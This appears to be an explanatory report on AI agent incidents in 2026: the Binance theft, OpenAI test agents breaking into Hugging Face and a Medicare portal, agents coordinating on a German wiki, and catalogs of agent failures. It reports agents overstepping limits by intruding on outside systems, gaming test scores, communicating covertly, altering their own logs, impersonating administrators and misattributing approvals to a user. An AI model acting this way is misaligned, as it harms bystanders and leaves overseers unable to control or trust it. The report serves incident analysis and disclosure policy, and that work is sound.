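Binance promised to cover the loss itself. By early November it had replaced about 95% of the stolen coins from corporate, emergency and insurance funds, according to The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026). The $3.6 billion in the headline is a separate amount, the net sum that left the exchange after withdrawals resumed. The customers were bystanders, and they got their money back after a period when they couldn't withdraw it.

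### How important the AI tool was

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the one new element in the theft was that the victim had AI, whereas most experts have worried about attackers having it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says of the other steps, including the tampered download, the fake recruiter and the over-broad credential, "None of it required a model". But Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI is making hacking "so much easier now", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

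Zhao was talking about attackers using AI, but Binance's public findings do not show that these attackers had any AI of their own. The personal photos and videos they used to win the second engineer's trust could have been AI-generated, but that is a guess. On the evidence so far, Segal is closer to being right. He is not neutral, because his company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, and a theft that began with a fake interview is good for its business. His claim is also narrower than it sounds, because the tool could be new in a case like this without being important to the outcome.

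Some coverage gave AI a much larger part. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) bases its headline on the June break-in, when the engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool. But the attackers had tampered with an ordinary installer, and an engineer looking for a text editor could have fallen for a similar advertisement. Constantin begins *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) by writing that the attackers used an internal AI tool to take control of the wallets. Further down, she explains more exactly that the tool helped the attackers reach two developers' systems, and that they then used stolen credentials to get to the wallets.

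### Dividing a loss between an agent and an attacker

It is unclear whether the tool was an agent, and the facts needed to decide how much of the $6.3 billion to attribute to it are not public. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that Binance is withholding some technical details so that nobody can use them to plan new attacks.

If the attackers gave the AI tool requests in the second engineer's name, and it carried them out with permissions he did not have, then the tool would have given them access they lacked, and the model would have chosen some of the harmful steps. If they only found a password stored with the tool, the model's decisions would have played no part, and any internal program holding the same password would have served them equally well. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which may suggest that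 the tool had more access than it should have. This is weak evidence, because Binance also rebuilt or replaced the other systems the attackers went through.

It is also unclear what the attackers would have done without the tool. They might well have found another route, since they had broken into a wallet engineer's computer without it in June, and Binance counted 57 other suspected North Korean attempts that it stopped in 2026. But Binance caught the June break-in quickly and missed the one in October, perhaps because of the tool.

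A rough estimate of the tool's share of the loss is the total loss multiplied by the chance that the theft would have failed without the tool. That share is $630 million if the chance was 10% and about $5.7 billion if it was 90%. Nobody has published anything that would narrow the range.

The same calculation applies to every other cause, and the results need not add up to $6.3 billion. If the theft would certainly have failed without the fake interview, and would also certainly have failed without the credential on the wallet engineer's machine, then each accounts for the whole amount. The slow response was another cause. According to Greig, the first withdrawals took almost $400 million, and much of the rest left after Binance had received an alert. A ready procedure for cutting off access might have saved billions, even with no change to the AI tool.

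Even if the tool contributed to the loss, that would not by itself make it to blame. The thieves meant to steal, and there is no sign that the tool did anything its permissions did not allow. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a column published the day before Binance's report, the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) argues that a break-in does not automatically make the company liable. Lee says legal disputes will depend on whether the company took precautions in proportion to the risk, and on whether excessive permissions and weak controls made the damage worse. Lee wants companies to record what an AI system read, which functions it ran and who approved the important steps. For Binance, such a record would show whether the model acted on the attackers' requests or the tool merely held a password they could use. Binance has hired an outside firm to check its findings, and that review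 could answer the question if Binance publishes enough of it.

### Money within reach

Responsibility for the wallet transfer is easier to assign. Nobody else chose the amount, so nearly all of the loss resulted from the agent's mistake and Pash's decision to let it send any sum without a check. The Binance tool's share of responsibility may be tiny by comparison, but one ten-thousandth of $6.3 billion is $630,000, more than any published value of the LOBSTAR transfer. Ranking agent failures by dollars lost would put Binance far above Lobstar Wilde, although the evidence that an agent did something wrong is much stronger for Lobstar Wilde.

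The two losses differed in size mostly because of how much money could be reached. Lobstar Wilde could lose only what was in its wallet. The Binance tool may have had no access to money itself, but it provided a route to engineers' computers, and through them to wallets holding billions. An owner estimating the most an agent could cost has to include such indirect routes.

In August 2026, two months before the theft, Binance launched Agent OS, a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), the service has no built-in loss limits and leaves customers to set their own through subaccounts. A customer who puts $500 in a subaccount should lose no more than about $500 if the agent misplaces a decimal point or a thief takes it over, as long as the agent can't find a key to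 the rest of the account.

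## OpenAI agents that entered other organizations' systems

Jer Crane and Nik Pash lost data and money to agents they had chosen to use. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing caused trouble for organizations that hadn't chosen to use them: Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets; a small German wiki about programming; and the Australian agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agents got around restrictions meant to contain them or to keep outsiders out.

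### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes a break-in that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The system gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It didn't know whose agents were responsible, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

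Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had been running an internal test of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models without some of the safeguards that keep its commercial products from helping with hacking, to measure the most they could do. The exercises had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The agents attacked the company because they inferred it might hold material that would help them score well.

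It is less certain what material the agents wanted. OpenAI first wrote that they were after the solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to study the agents' behavior, concluded that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On either account, the agents broke into a company's servers for the sake of a test score. The two groups counted about 700 agents that took part.

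OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials to its messaging platform. Some also copied private evaluation data into a dataset that anyone could download.

The cleanup was much larger than the theft. Hugging Face had to rebuild around a third of its IT network, according to a story on Hiru News, a Sri Lankan site, that appears to reprint the BBC's report. SANS, a security training organization, gives the same fraction and explains that the agents had scattered code from their exercises across the machines. Nobody could tell this code apart from real rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep inside a system, so Hugging Face replaced the machines it could not prove clean. SANS adds that, according to Hugging Face, the agents took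 no user data. The company still advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help from OpenAI, whose staff did not know that their agents were responsible. Forlini reports that on July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about odd activity on its own network, and by the next day it had connected that activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the extent of this activity. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

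Most of what the public knows about the agents' side of the intrusions comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood had a few days in OpenAI's offices and examined only July 7 to 13, on terms that OpenAI set. Their review did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared this to investigating a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. This is a little harsh, because METR received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, and Hugging Face published its own findings before it knew who was responsible. The account of the damage to Hugging Face therefore rests on the victim's evidence.

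### A German programming wiki, from May 2026

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. For roughly two months from mid-May, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to exchange advice about cheating on the tasks OpenAI had set them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, takes the details from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. The wiki's moderators started deleting the pages in June, but the agents kept using the wiki.

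Nolan writes that the agents "hijacked" the site, which describes how they used it, but they did not have to break in because anyone can edit the wiki. She does not report any data theft. The agents made thousands of junk edits, which people had to spend time removing. This harmed a bystander, though on a much smaller scale than at Hugging Face.

About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can pick a username, so the names alone would be weak evidence, but OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it in early September.

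OpenAI has not said when it found out. The Nightingale researchers noticed that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the site linked to OpenAI web addresses, and they inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The edits had gone on for two months from mid-May, so if the researchers are right, OpenAI knew by mid-July, about seven weeks before the public did. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on anyone, but that denial does not address the claim about executives.

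Nolan says the agents on the wiki were being evaluated. Some of them may have been in training instead, because OpenAI's report on Hugging Face describes agents starting to leave each other notes on outside systems during training. Nothing suggests that any of them were part of a product available to customers.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June 2026

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into non-public parts of the server for the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia uses this site to publish figures about health programs, which anyone can download without an account. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails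 and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23.

In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI said the agent had read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI's public statement was vaguer, mentioning aggregate health statistics (totals for groups of people) and internal file names, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

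Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown treated this as an allegation that OpenAI's account did not support. OpenAI's email partly supports it, because in it OpenAI admitted that the agent wrote one small test file. The forensic investigation was to determine whether there were others.

Governments and patients had more reason to worry about personal records. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Novaknown reports that the Australian government also had no evidence of access to personal Medicare or patient records. These findings depend on how complete the logs are, and the flaw let the agent run instructions on the server. Still, the portal exists to publish totals, and OpenAI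 and the government agreed on this point while disagreeing on others.

The number of systems involved is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says that the model reached four Australian government systems. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) calls the three besides Medicare only "potentially compromised". This more cautious wording is better if the three include the Institute of Health and Welfare, because the agent's attempt there failed.

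Information Age describes the agent as internal and lacking the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found the episode while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, so the agent was unreleased and was being either trained or tested. It is unclear from the published accounts which.

### How long it took to tell Canberra

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The delay is usually given as 84 days, from the agent's entry into the portal on June 18 to the arrival of OpenAI's email on September 10, but the first date is in US time and the second is in Australian time. In Australia, the agent entered between four and five in the morning on June 19, which makes the gap 83 days.

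For the first 54 of those days, apparently nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia knew. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, after searching what it called "billions" of runs. OpenAI then waited another 29 days. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's apology, which says that it wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

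The agent had found a way into a government server, and the vulnerability was still there when Services Australia's staff tested it in September. Anyone else who discovered it during those 29 days could have used it. A two-line warning in August would have let the agency fix it. Waiting for a full account would have been reasonable if only the accuracy of a report had been at stake, but the server's security was at stake too.

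OpenAI eventually sent a five-paragraph message to an inbox where the public reports security problems. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles said Altman did not mention the matter.

The tabled emails and texts show that the Australian government was slow as well. OpenAI's message arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning. Staff were supposed to check the inbox every day, but they first read the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and began to test the claim only after the weekend. On Tuesday, September 15, they confirmed the flaw, and Bot Mutiny reports that the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine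 days after the email arrived. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22, although the email had offered a briefing.

Some of this delay is easy to defend, because a public inbox probably receives many mistaken reports and an agency has to check a tip before it alerts the prime minister. The twelve days before anyone accepted the offer of a briefing are harder to excuse. According to Information Age, Australian government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The public learned of it on September 24, two weeks after the email.

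Counting only the time after OpenAI knew about the intrusion, its share of the delay was still about three times as long as the nine days in Canberra. Services Australia's weakness was in detection. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, whereas Services Australia learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI wrote to it.

### Who had to find out for themselves

The dates of the three cases compare as follows.

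| | Activity began | OpenAI knew | OpenAI told the victim | The public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | about July 10 | July 20 | July 20 or 21 | July 16 from the victim, July 21 from OpenAI |
| German wiki | mid-May | no date given | no date given | early September, from Reuters |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | by August 12 | September 10 | September 24, from the government |

OpenAI came forward fastest when the victim had already made the attack public. Hugging Face had its own security team, a log of more than 17,000 events and a public blog, and would probably have traced the agents eventually. The wiki's moderators could only delete pages. OpenAI may disclose what others are about to discover, or it may have treated the worst incident as the most urgent, which would be sensible. Three cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the victim of the worst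 incident was also the best equipped to trace the agents.

OpenAI gave two reasons for not disclosing the wiki case. It regarded the edits as a kind of misalignment (an AI system's failure to follow human intentions) that it had already disclosed, and it argued that the AI industry has no standard for reporting such behavior. The first reason has some force if disclosure is meant to inform researchers, who may learn little from a second example. But it doesn't justify leaving the wiki's owners uninformed, since they had a practical interest in knowing who was flooding their site with junk and whom to ask to stop it. The second reason is true, but OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to email the owners.

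OpenAI's statements in July had also left the wrong impression. On July 28 it wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, and that its models had used a small number of other accounts and public services. That wording doesn't rule out 15,000 unwanted edits to a wiki, but few readers would have guessed that this had happened. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether there were similar cases. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer.

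Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants disclosure to be mandatory. He called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview covered by CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Hiru News reports that he told CNN his company would not sue OpenAI, but that a cyberattack is a crime and should remain one. Delangue has an obvious interest because his company was the victim, but the rule would also apply to Hugging Face if its own agents escaped its control.

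Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that people know about the Hugging Face attack only because the two companies chose to disclose it. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events. That may be slightly too strong, because the clause on deceptive models in California's SB 53 might apply. METR and Redwood found that some agents worked on altering the records of their own actions. OpenAI could reply that a few altered records in a test do not increase the risk of a catastrophe, and it might win that argument.

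In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most serious ones within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. The Act may not have required the report, because 15,000 edits to a dormant website don't resemble its examples of serious incidents.

The usual objection to mandatory disclosure, that announcing a security hole before it is fixed helps attackers, is a good reason to delay telling the public but not the victim, who is the one able to fix the hole. A rule that gave developers a few days to notify anyone whose systems their agents had entered, and longer to publish, would have helped Services Australia and the wiki without exposing either. It wouldn't settle which entries are too trivial to report. An agent that posts one stray comment on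 a forum probably shouldn't require a legal notice.

### What withholding the products would have changed

If OpenAI had kept all of these agents from customers until they were reliable, the three victims would have been no better off. This is clearest for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it never meant to release that model, so no decision about release would have affected it.

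The other model in that attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have been on sale already. Toner describes it as OpenAI's most advanced public model, and OpenAI's first statement uses "pre-release" only for the model that ran alongside it. But the copies of Sol in the attack were part of OpenAI's own test and had production safeguards turned off, so withdrawing Sol from paying customers would not have stopped the test.

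A rule against early release could even increase this kind of harm. Showing that an agent is reliable requires testing, and testing for dangerous abilities means letting the agent try dangerous things. A developer that has to meet a stricter standard before it can sell an agent will probably test for longer and hold more capable unreleased models in the meantime. If it contains them badly, bystanders bear the risk before anyone benefits from the models. But developers train these models largely to sell them, so a long enough wait might mean fewer models to test, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

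Better isolation of agents during training and testing would have helped the victims, as would monitoring close enough to notice when that isolation failed. OpenAI says it is now building both, and it delayed some of its training while it made changes.

Hugging Face's experience also shows that restricting released models can hinder defenders. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The work meant submitting large quantities of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The attacking agents, meanwhile, had been running with reduced safeguards. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and did in hours what they say would usually take days. Hugging Face says this is no argument against safeguards on commercial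 models, and it advises other companies to have a model of their own ready before an attack. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders fuller access. A narrower release would have made things worse for Hugging Face unless it included a similar exception for defenders.

### A warning about released agents

The same facts can also be read as a reason for developers to hesitate before releasing agents. If agents in a laboratory will break into a company for the sake of a score, perhaps the agents that customers use would do similar things. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and wrote that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

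There are good reasons not to generalize directly from that attack to products. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, had reduced the safeguards that would normally interfere, and had given some of them almost unlimited time to reason, far more than its customers can. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An agent that sorts email works under very different conditions. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent had really run amok. On this view, it pursued its goal much further than anyone wanted.

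That reassures me less about safety than about malice, since the owner of a released agent also gives it a goal and hopes it will stop at the right point. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the attack. Two of them, unauthorized communication and agents adopting each other's goals, matter mainly where many agents run together. The other two could affect a person with a single agent: completing a task in an unintended way that earns a good score, and persisting when the task looks impossible.

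The Medicare case did less damage but is the better evidence for a warning, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It was researching medical spending, a task a journalist or student might well give a commercial agent. When it could not get the data from one government site, it broke into another. Fortune (2026) describes other cases revealed in September that also began with routine work. One group of agents was coordinating on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Others, while looking up FBI crime data, sent tens of thousands of requests to a page at Vanderbilt University and left a user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

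Released agents have done milder versions of the same thing. The coding agent at PocketOS and the agent that booked Andrew's gym classes were both doing routine jobs, and each bypassed an obstacle that a careful person would have reported. These cases are evidence that overreach also happens outside laboratories, though they don't prove that a released agent would break into a government server.

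OpenAI's commercial safeguards might prevent the worst of these incidents. The Hugging Face test ran without some of them, including classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block high-risk hacking. A classifier could plausibly have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and perhaps the entry into the Medicare server. It would have done little at PocketOS, where the agent used a valid key to send a request that looked ordinary. So a released agent is probably less likely than a laboratory one to break into a stranger's computer, but it may be just as likely to misuse access that somebody has left available to it.

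The strength of the warning also depends on whether developers can detect such behavior in newer models. OpenAI found many of its cases by having monitoring programs read its agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, and it is spending more on this monitoring. But Nolan reports that when OpenAI began releasing its next model, Astra, the company's own evaluations showed that the chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior. Monitoring that works well on last summer's logs may therefore miss the same conduct in the model customers are using now.

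OpenAI could settle part of the disagreement with an experiment. It has the prompts from the Medicare run and the other everyday research tasks, so it could run the same model on them many times against isolated copies of the websites, with the commercial safeguards on in half the runs. If the break-ins disappeared with the safeguards on, the summer's cases would be weak evidence about released agents. If a few remained, customers would have reason to want to know how often they happen.

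### Nineteen cases, and three at Anthropic

Anthropic has also reported unauthorized access to three outside companies, so carelessness at OpenAI probably doesn't fully explain the problem. Anthropic's report also shows that a developer can make such cases public without an industry standard.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Something may have gone wrong in a particular batch of models. OpenAI began training several new research models in those two months and found that unauthorized communication between agents rose during one of the training runs. If a faulty batch explains the cluster, the problem may be fairly specific, and OpenAI may be able to fix it with further training. But most of the cases may also come from those months because OpenAI's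 investigators looked hardest there once they knew about the Hugging Face incident.

The 19 cases don't show that such behavior almost never happens, even though dividing them by the "billions" of runs that OpenAI searched gives a rate well under one in fifty million. One case can cover many runs. The Hugging Face attack, which involved some 700 agents, counts as one of the 19. The total also includes only what OpenAI's monitors caught and the company chose to publish, and most of the runs searched may have offered no opportunity to enter anybody else's system. The figure that would matter to a bystander is how often an agent oversteps when it is stuck and has a way out, and neither company has published it.

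## What catalogs of incidents can and cannot show

OpenAI found its 19 published cases by searching its own logs. Other groups have collected agent failures from many companies, and people now quote the totals in arguments about deployment. But the groups used very different rules about what to include, so a larger total doesn't mean agents do more harm.

### Why 24% is not a failure rate

The Agent Incident Registry had 487 records in September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. They included a record only if they could open a source for it and quote a sentence establishing that the event happened, and they set aside 52 leads that failed this test. One person assigned the labels and another checked them all. The checker could see the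 first person's labels, so the check does not show how often two people working separately would have agreed.

Some of the 487 records concern self-driving machines, attacks on AI systems, or people who acted on bad output. In 336 records, a generative system (one built on a model that produces text or other content) took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

The share of records that involve harm, 24%, mostly reflects what people publish, so it can't be read as the chance that an agent does harm. Of the 336 records, 242 are flaws that researchers reported or attacks that they demonstrated, and only three of those harmed anyone. The other 94 are accidents and real attacks, and 78 of those harmed someone. If researchers had published another 242 harmless demonstrations, the share would have dropped to 14% without any agent becoming safer.

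One website, run by an independent security researcher, supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Without that site, the share of records involving realized harm is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have a reason to make agents look dangerous, but they refuse to treat the catalog as a measure of risk, which runs against that interest.

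The number of records also depends on what counts as one event. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added a record about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reportedly saved passwords and keys in settings files that developers then published. Researchers found 31,088 distinct secrets in public code repositories, and 5,343 of them still worked. The database counts all of this as one incident, but counting each working secret separately would give eleven times as many incidents as the whole Registry contains. Sidhu and colleagues say there is still no agreement on whether a failure that recurs across many users is one incident or many.

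### Accidents in use and attacks in demonstrations

Wang, Alam and colleagues built their catalog, ROGUE-AI, to find incidents they could reconstruct. Using AI agents to search the web, they found 253 reports published between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept 199 after dropping those they could not verify, those in which the agent's own choice did not cause the harm, and those that would require training a model to reproduce.

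Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in real use, and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product. Another 28 came from developers' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

The real harm and the demonstrated attacks had very different causes. Of the 72 cases of real harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections, whereas 88 of the 89 demonstrations had an attacker and 76 were prompt injections. The most common real harm was data loss, with 32 cases, while researchers' prompt injections mostly disclosed private data. In 23 of the 72 real cases, the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount. In another 21, it took a drastic step that a well-run office would have required someone to confirm.

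Security researchers have therefore concentrated on a danger that accounts for little of the recorded damage. Their work has still been useful, because companies fixed some of the flaws before criminals used them. The count of two prompt injections is also probably too low, since the records are likely to miss successful attacks more often than accidents. The owner of a deleted database usually notices quickly, but an agent that sends a customer list to a thief may leave no visible trace.

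The labels for whether an attacker was involved are fairly reliable. Two language models from different companies assigned them, and a third settled disagreements. When the third model later relabeled the 72 cases without access to the earlier answers, its labels matched the originals in 66 cases. Even if the other six were all attacks, 56 of the 72 cases would still be accidents.

In the Registry, 44 of the 81 realized harms came from real attacks and 34 from accidents, so attackers were involved in more than half the cases, compared with about one in seven in ROGUE-AI. Different inclusion rules probably explain most of the gap. ROGUE-AI excludes agents whose owners were malicious and puts attack campaigns in a separate group, while the Registry has a category for deliberate misuse. A case in which a criminal used an agent to rob strangers would count in the Registry but not among ROGUE-AI's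 72.

Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their inbox should weigh ROGUE-AI more heavily, because they don't plan to misuse the agent. A government that wants to know how agents affect crime would learn more from the Registry.

### Complaints on X and the word "scheming"

Many failures never reach the news or a security advisory. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for them on X, where users often post screenshots of what an AI system has done. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so a system must both act against what its users or developers want and conceal something about doing so. They also collect "scheming-related" behavior, which may have only one of these features.

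The researchers began with 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. An inexpensive language model, instructed to keep doubtful posts, removed the clearly irrelevant ones and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A post counted if it scored at least 5, which meant it gave clear evidence of misaligned or covert behavior and that such behavior was a better explanation than an ordinary error. This left 895 posts, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

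The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold.

The total depends on the cutoff, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring model on 52 posts and found that it matched the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers matched each other. That is a good result for this kind of task, but the model and the reviewers could still differ by a point, which would be enough to exclude any incident that scored 5.

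The journalist Satyen Bordoloi objects that the data can't support the word "scheming", which implies planning, a hidden agenda and a self that wants something. An agent that deletes files, he argues, may have misread an instruction or lost track of its context. Moody (2026) makes a similar complaint about the word "rogue" in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*.

Two incidents in the collection support Bordoloi. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the clearing of Summer Yue's inbox as misalignment, although a lost instruction is the more likely cause. They also write that someone "social-engineered" Lobstar Wilde into its transfer, but the transfer was probably the agent's own mistake. Nothing suggests that either agent hid what it was doing.

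Bordoloi goes too far, though, when he attributes all 698 incidents to failures of capability, permissions and the like. In one, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, acted on it, and then told the user that the user had written it. Moody describes something similar on the German wiki, where some of OpenAI's agents edited under an administrator's name with one Latin letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Calling such behavior a simple mistake leaves out that it misleads people, whatever was happening inside the models.

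The highest-scoring incident, the only one with an 8, is also disputed. An agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Bordoloi suggests that the agent's owner may have told it to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply in effect that the owner later shared the agent's standing instructions, which were not explicitly designed to produce such an attack. That makes it less likely that the owner ordered the post, though the owner could have done so separately.

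Bordoloi also divides 698 by 183,420, gets about 0.4%, and concludes that AI systems don't scheme the other 99.6% of the time. This is a mistake, because a filter had already picked out the 183,420 posts for apparent misbehavior, so they are not a sample of ordinary use. He is right that a random sample of ordinary conversations would be better, but the 100 users he proposes would be far too few to catch a rare failure.

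Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. Some screenshots may be fake or misleading, and they searched only X, where technology workers are overrepresented. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior. They found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test or pretending to be better aligned during training, two behaviors that worry researchers most, although both would be hard to see in ordinary use. They also concede that the most serious harms they found may be better explained by limited ability than by scheming, which is hard to establish in any individual case.

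### METR's two scales

METR avoids some of this difficulty by scoring overreach and deception separately. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and its *Progress Report* (2026) defines the scales. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, for instance by escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment) or using resources that weren't meant for it. Deception measures what it did to avoid detection, such as lying or erasing evidence. An agent that openly breaks a rule scores high on overreach and low on deception, and METR doesn't have to decide whether it was scheming. METR still has to judge whether the agent acted knowingly, which is easier with a full transcript than with a screenshot.

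The list has 44 incidents, the same number The Decoder gives for the METR report on which the list is based. METR published that report in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if someone had been doing it.

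METR's own tests supplied 18 of the incidents, two companies shared one each anonymously, and 24 came from public documents. Twenty-one of the public incidents came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. The likelier explanation for this gap is that Anthropic published more detail about its models' failures, not that its models behave seven times worse than OpenAI's. A company that published nothing wouldn't appear among the 24.

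METR also left out most of the cheating it saw. It judged more than 100 solutions from its tests to be cheating and listed only the cases it found most interesting. The list is useful for learning what agents can do, but its length is weak evidence of how often they cheat.

### How use and reporting change the count

The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities that a catalog doesn't record separately: how many tasks people give agents (the exposure), how often agents fail per task, and what share of the failures people report.

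Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and people report 100 incidents. The next year, agents carry out 30 million tasks and people report 200. Reported incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 per million tasks to about 6.7.

That calculation assumes that the share of failures reported stays the same. If people reported one failure in ten in the first year, there were 1,000 failures, or 100 per million tasks. If they then got used to such failures and reported only one in twenty, the 200 reports in the second year would represent 4,000 failures, and the rate would have gone up by a third. If publicity instead led them to report one in five, the same 200 reports would represent 1,000 failures, and the rate would have fallen by two thirds.

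The 4.9-fold rise on X has the same problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare it with the 1.7-fold rise in posts that passed their first filter, which partly corrects for how much people were complaining about AI but not for how much work agents were doing. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, after the collection period had begun. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic later found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025.

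If the use of agents only doubled over those five months, and people reported the same share of failures, the failure rate rose about 2.5-fold. If use grew fivefold, the rate did not rise. The published figures don't rule out either possibility. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the increase in reported incidents.

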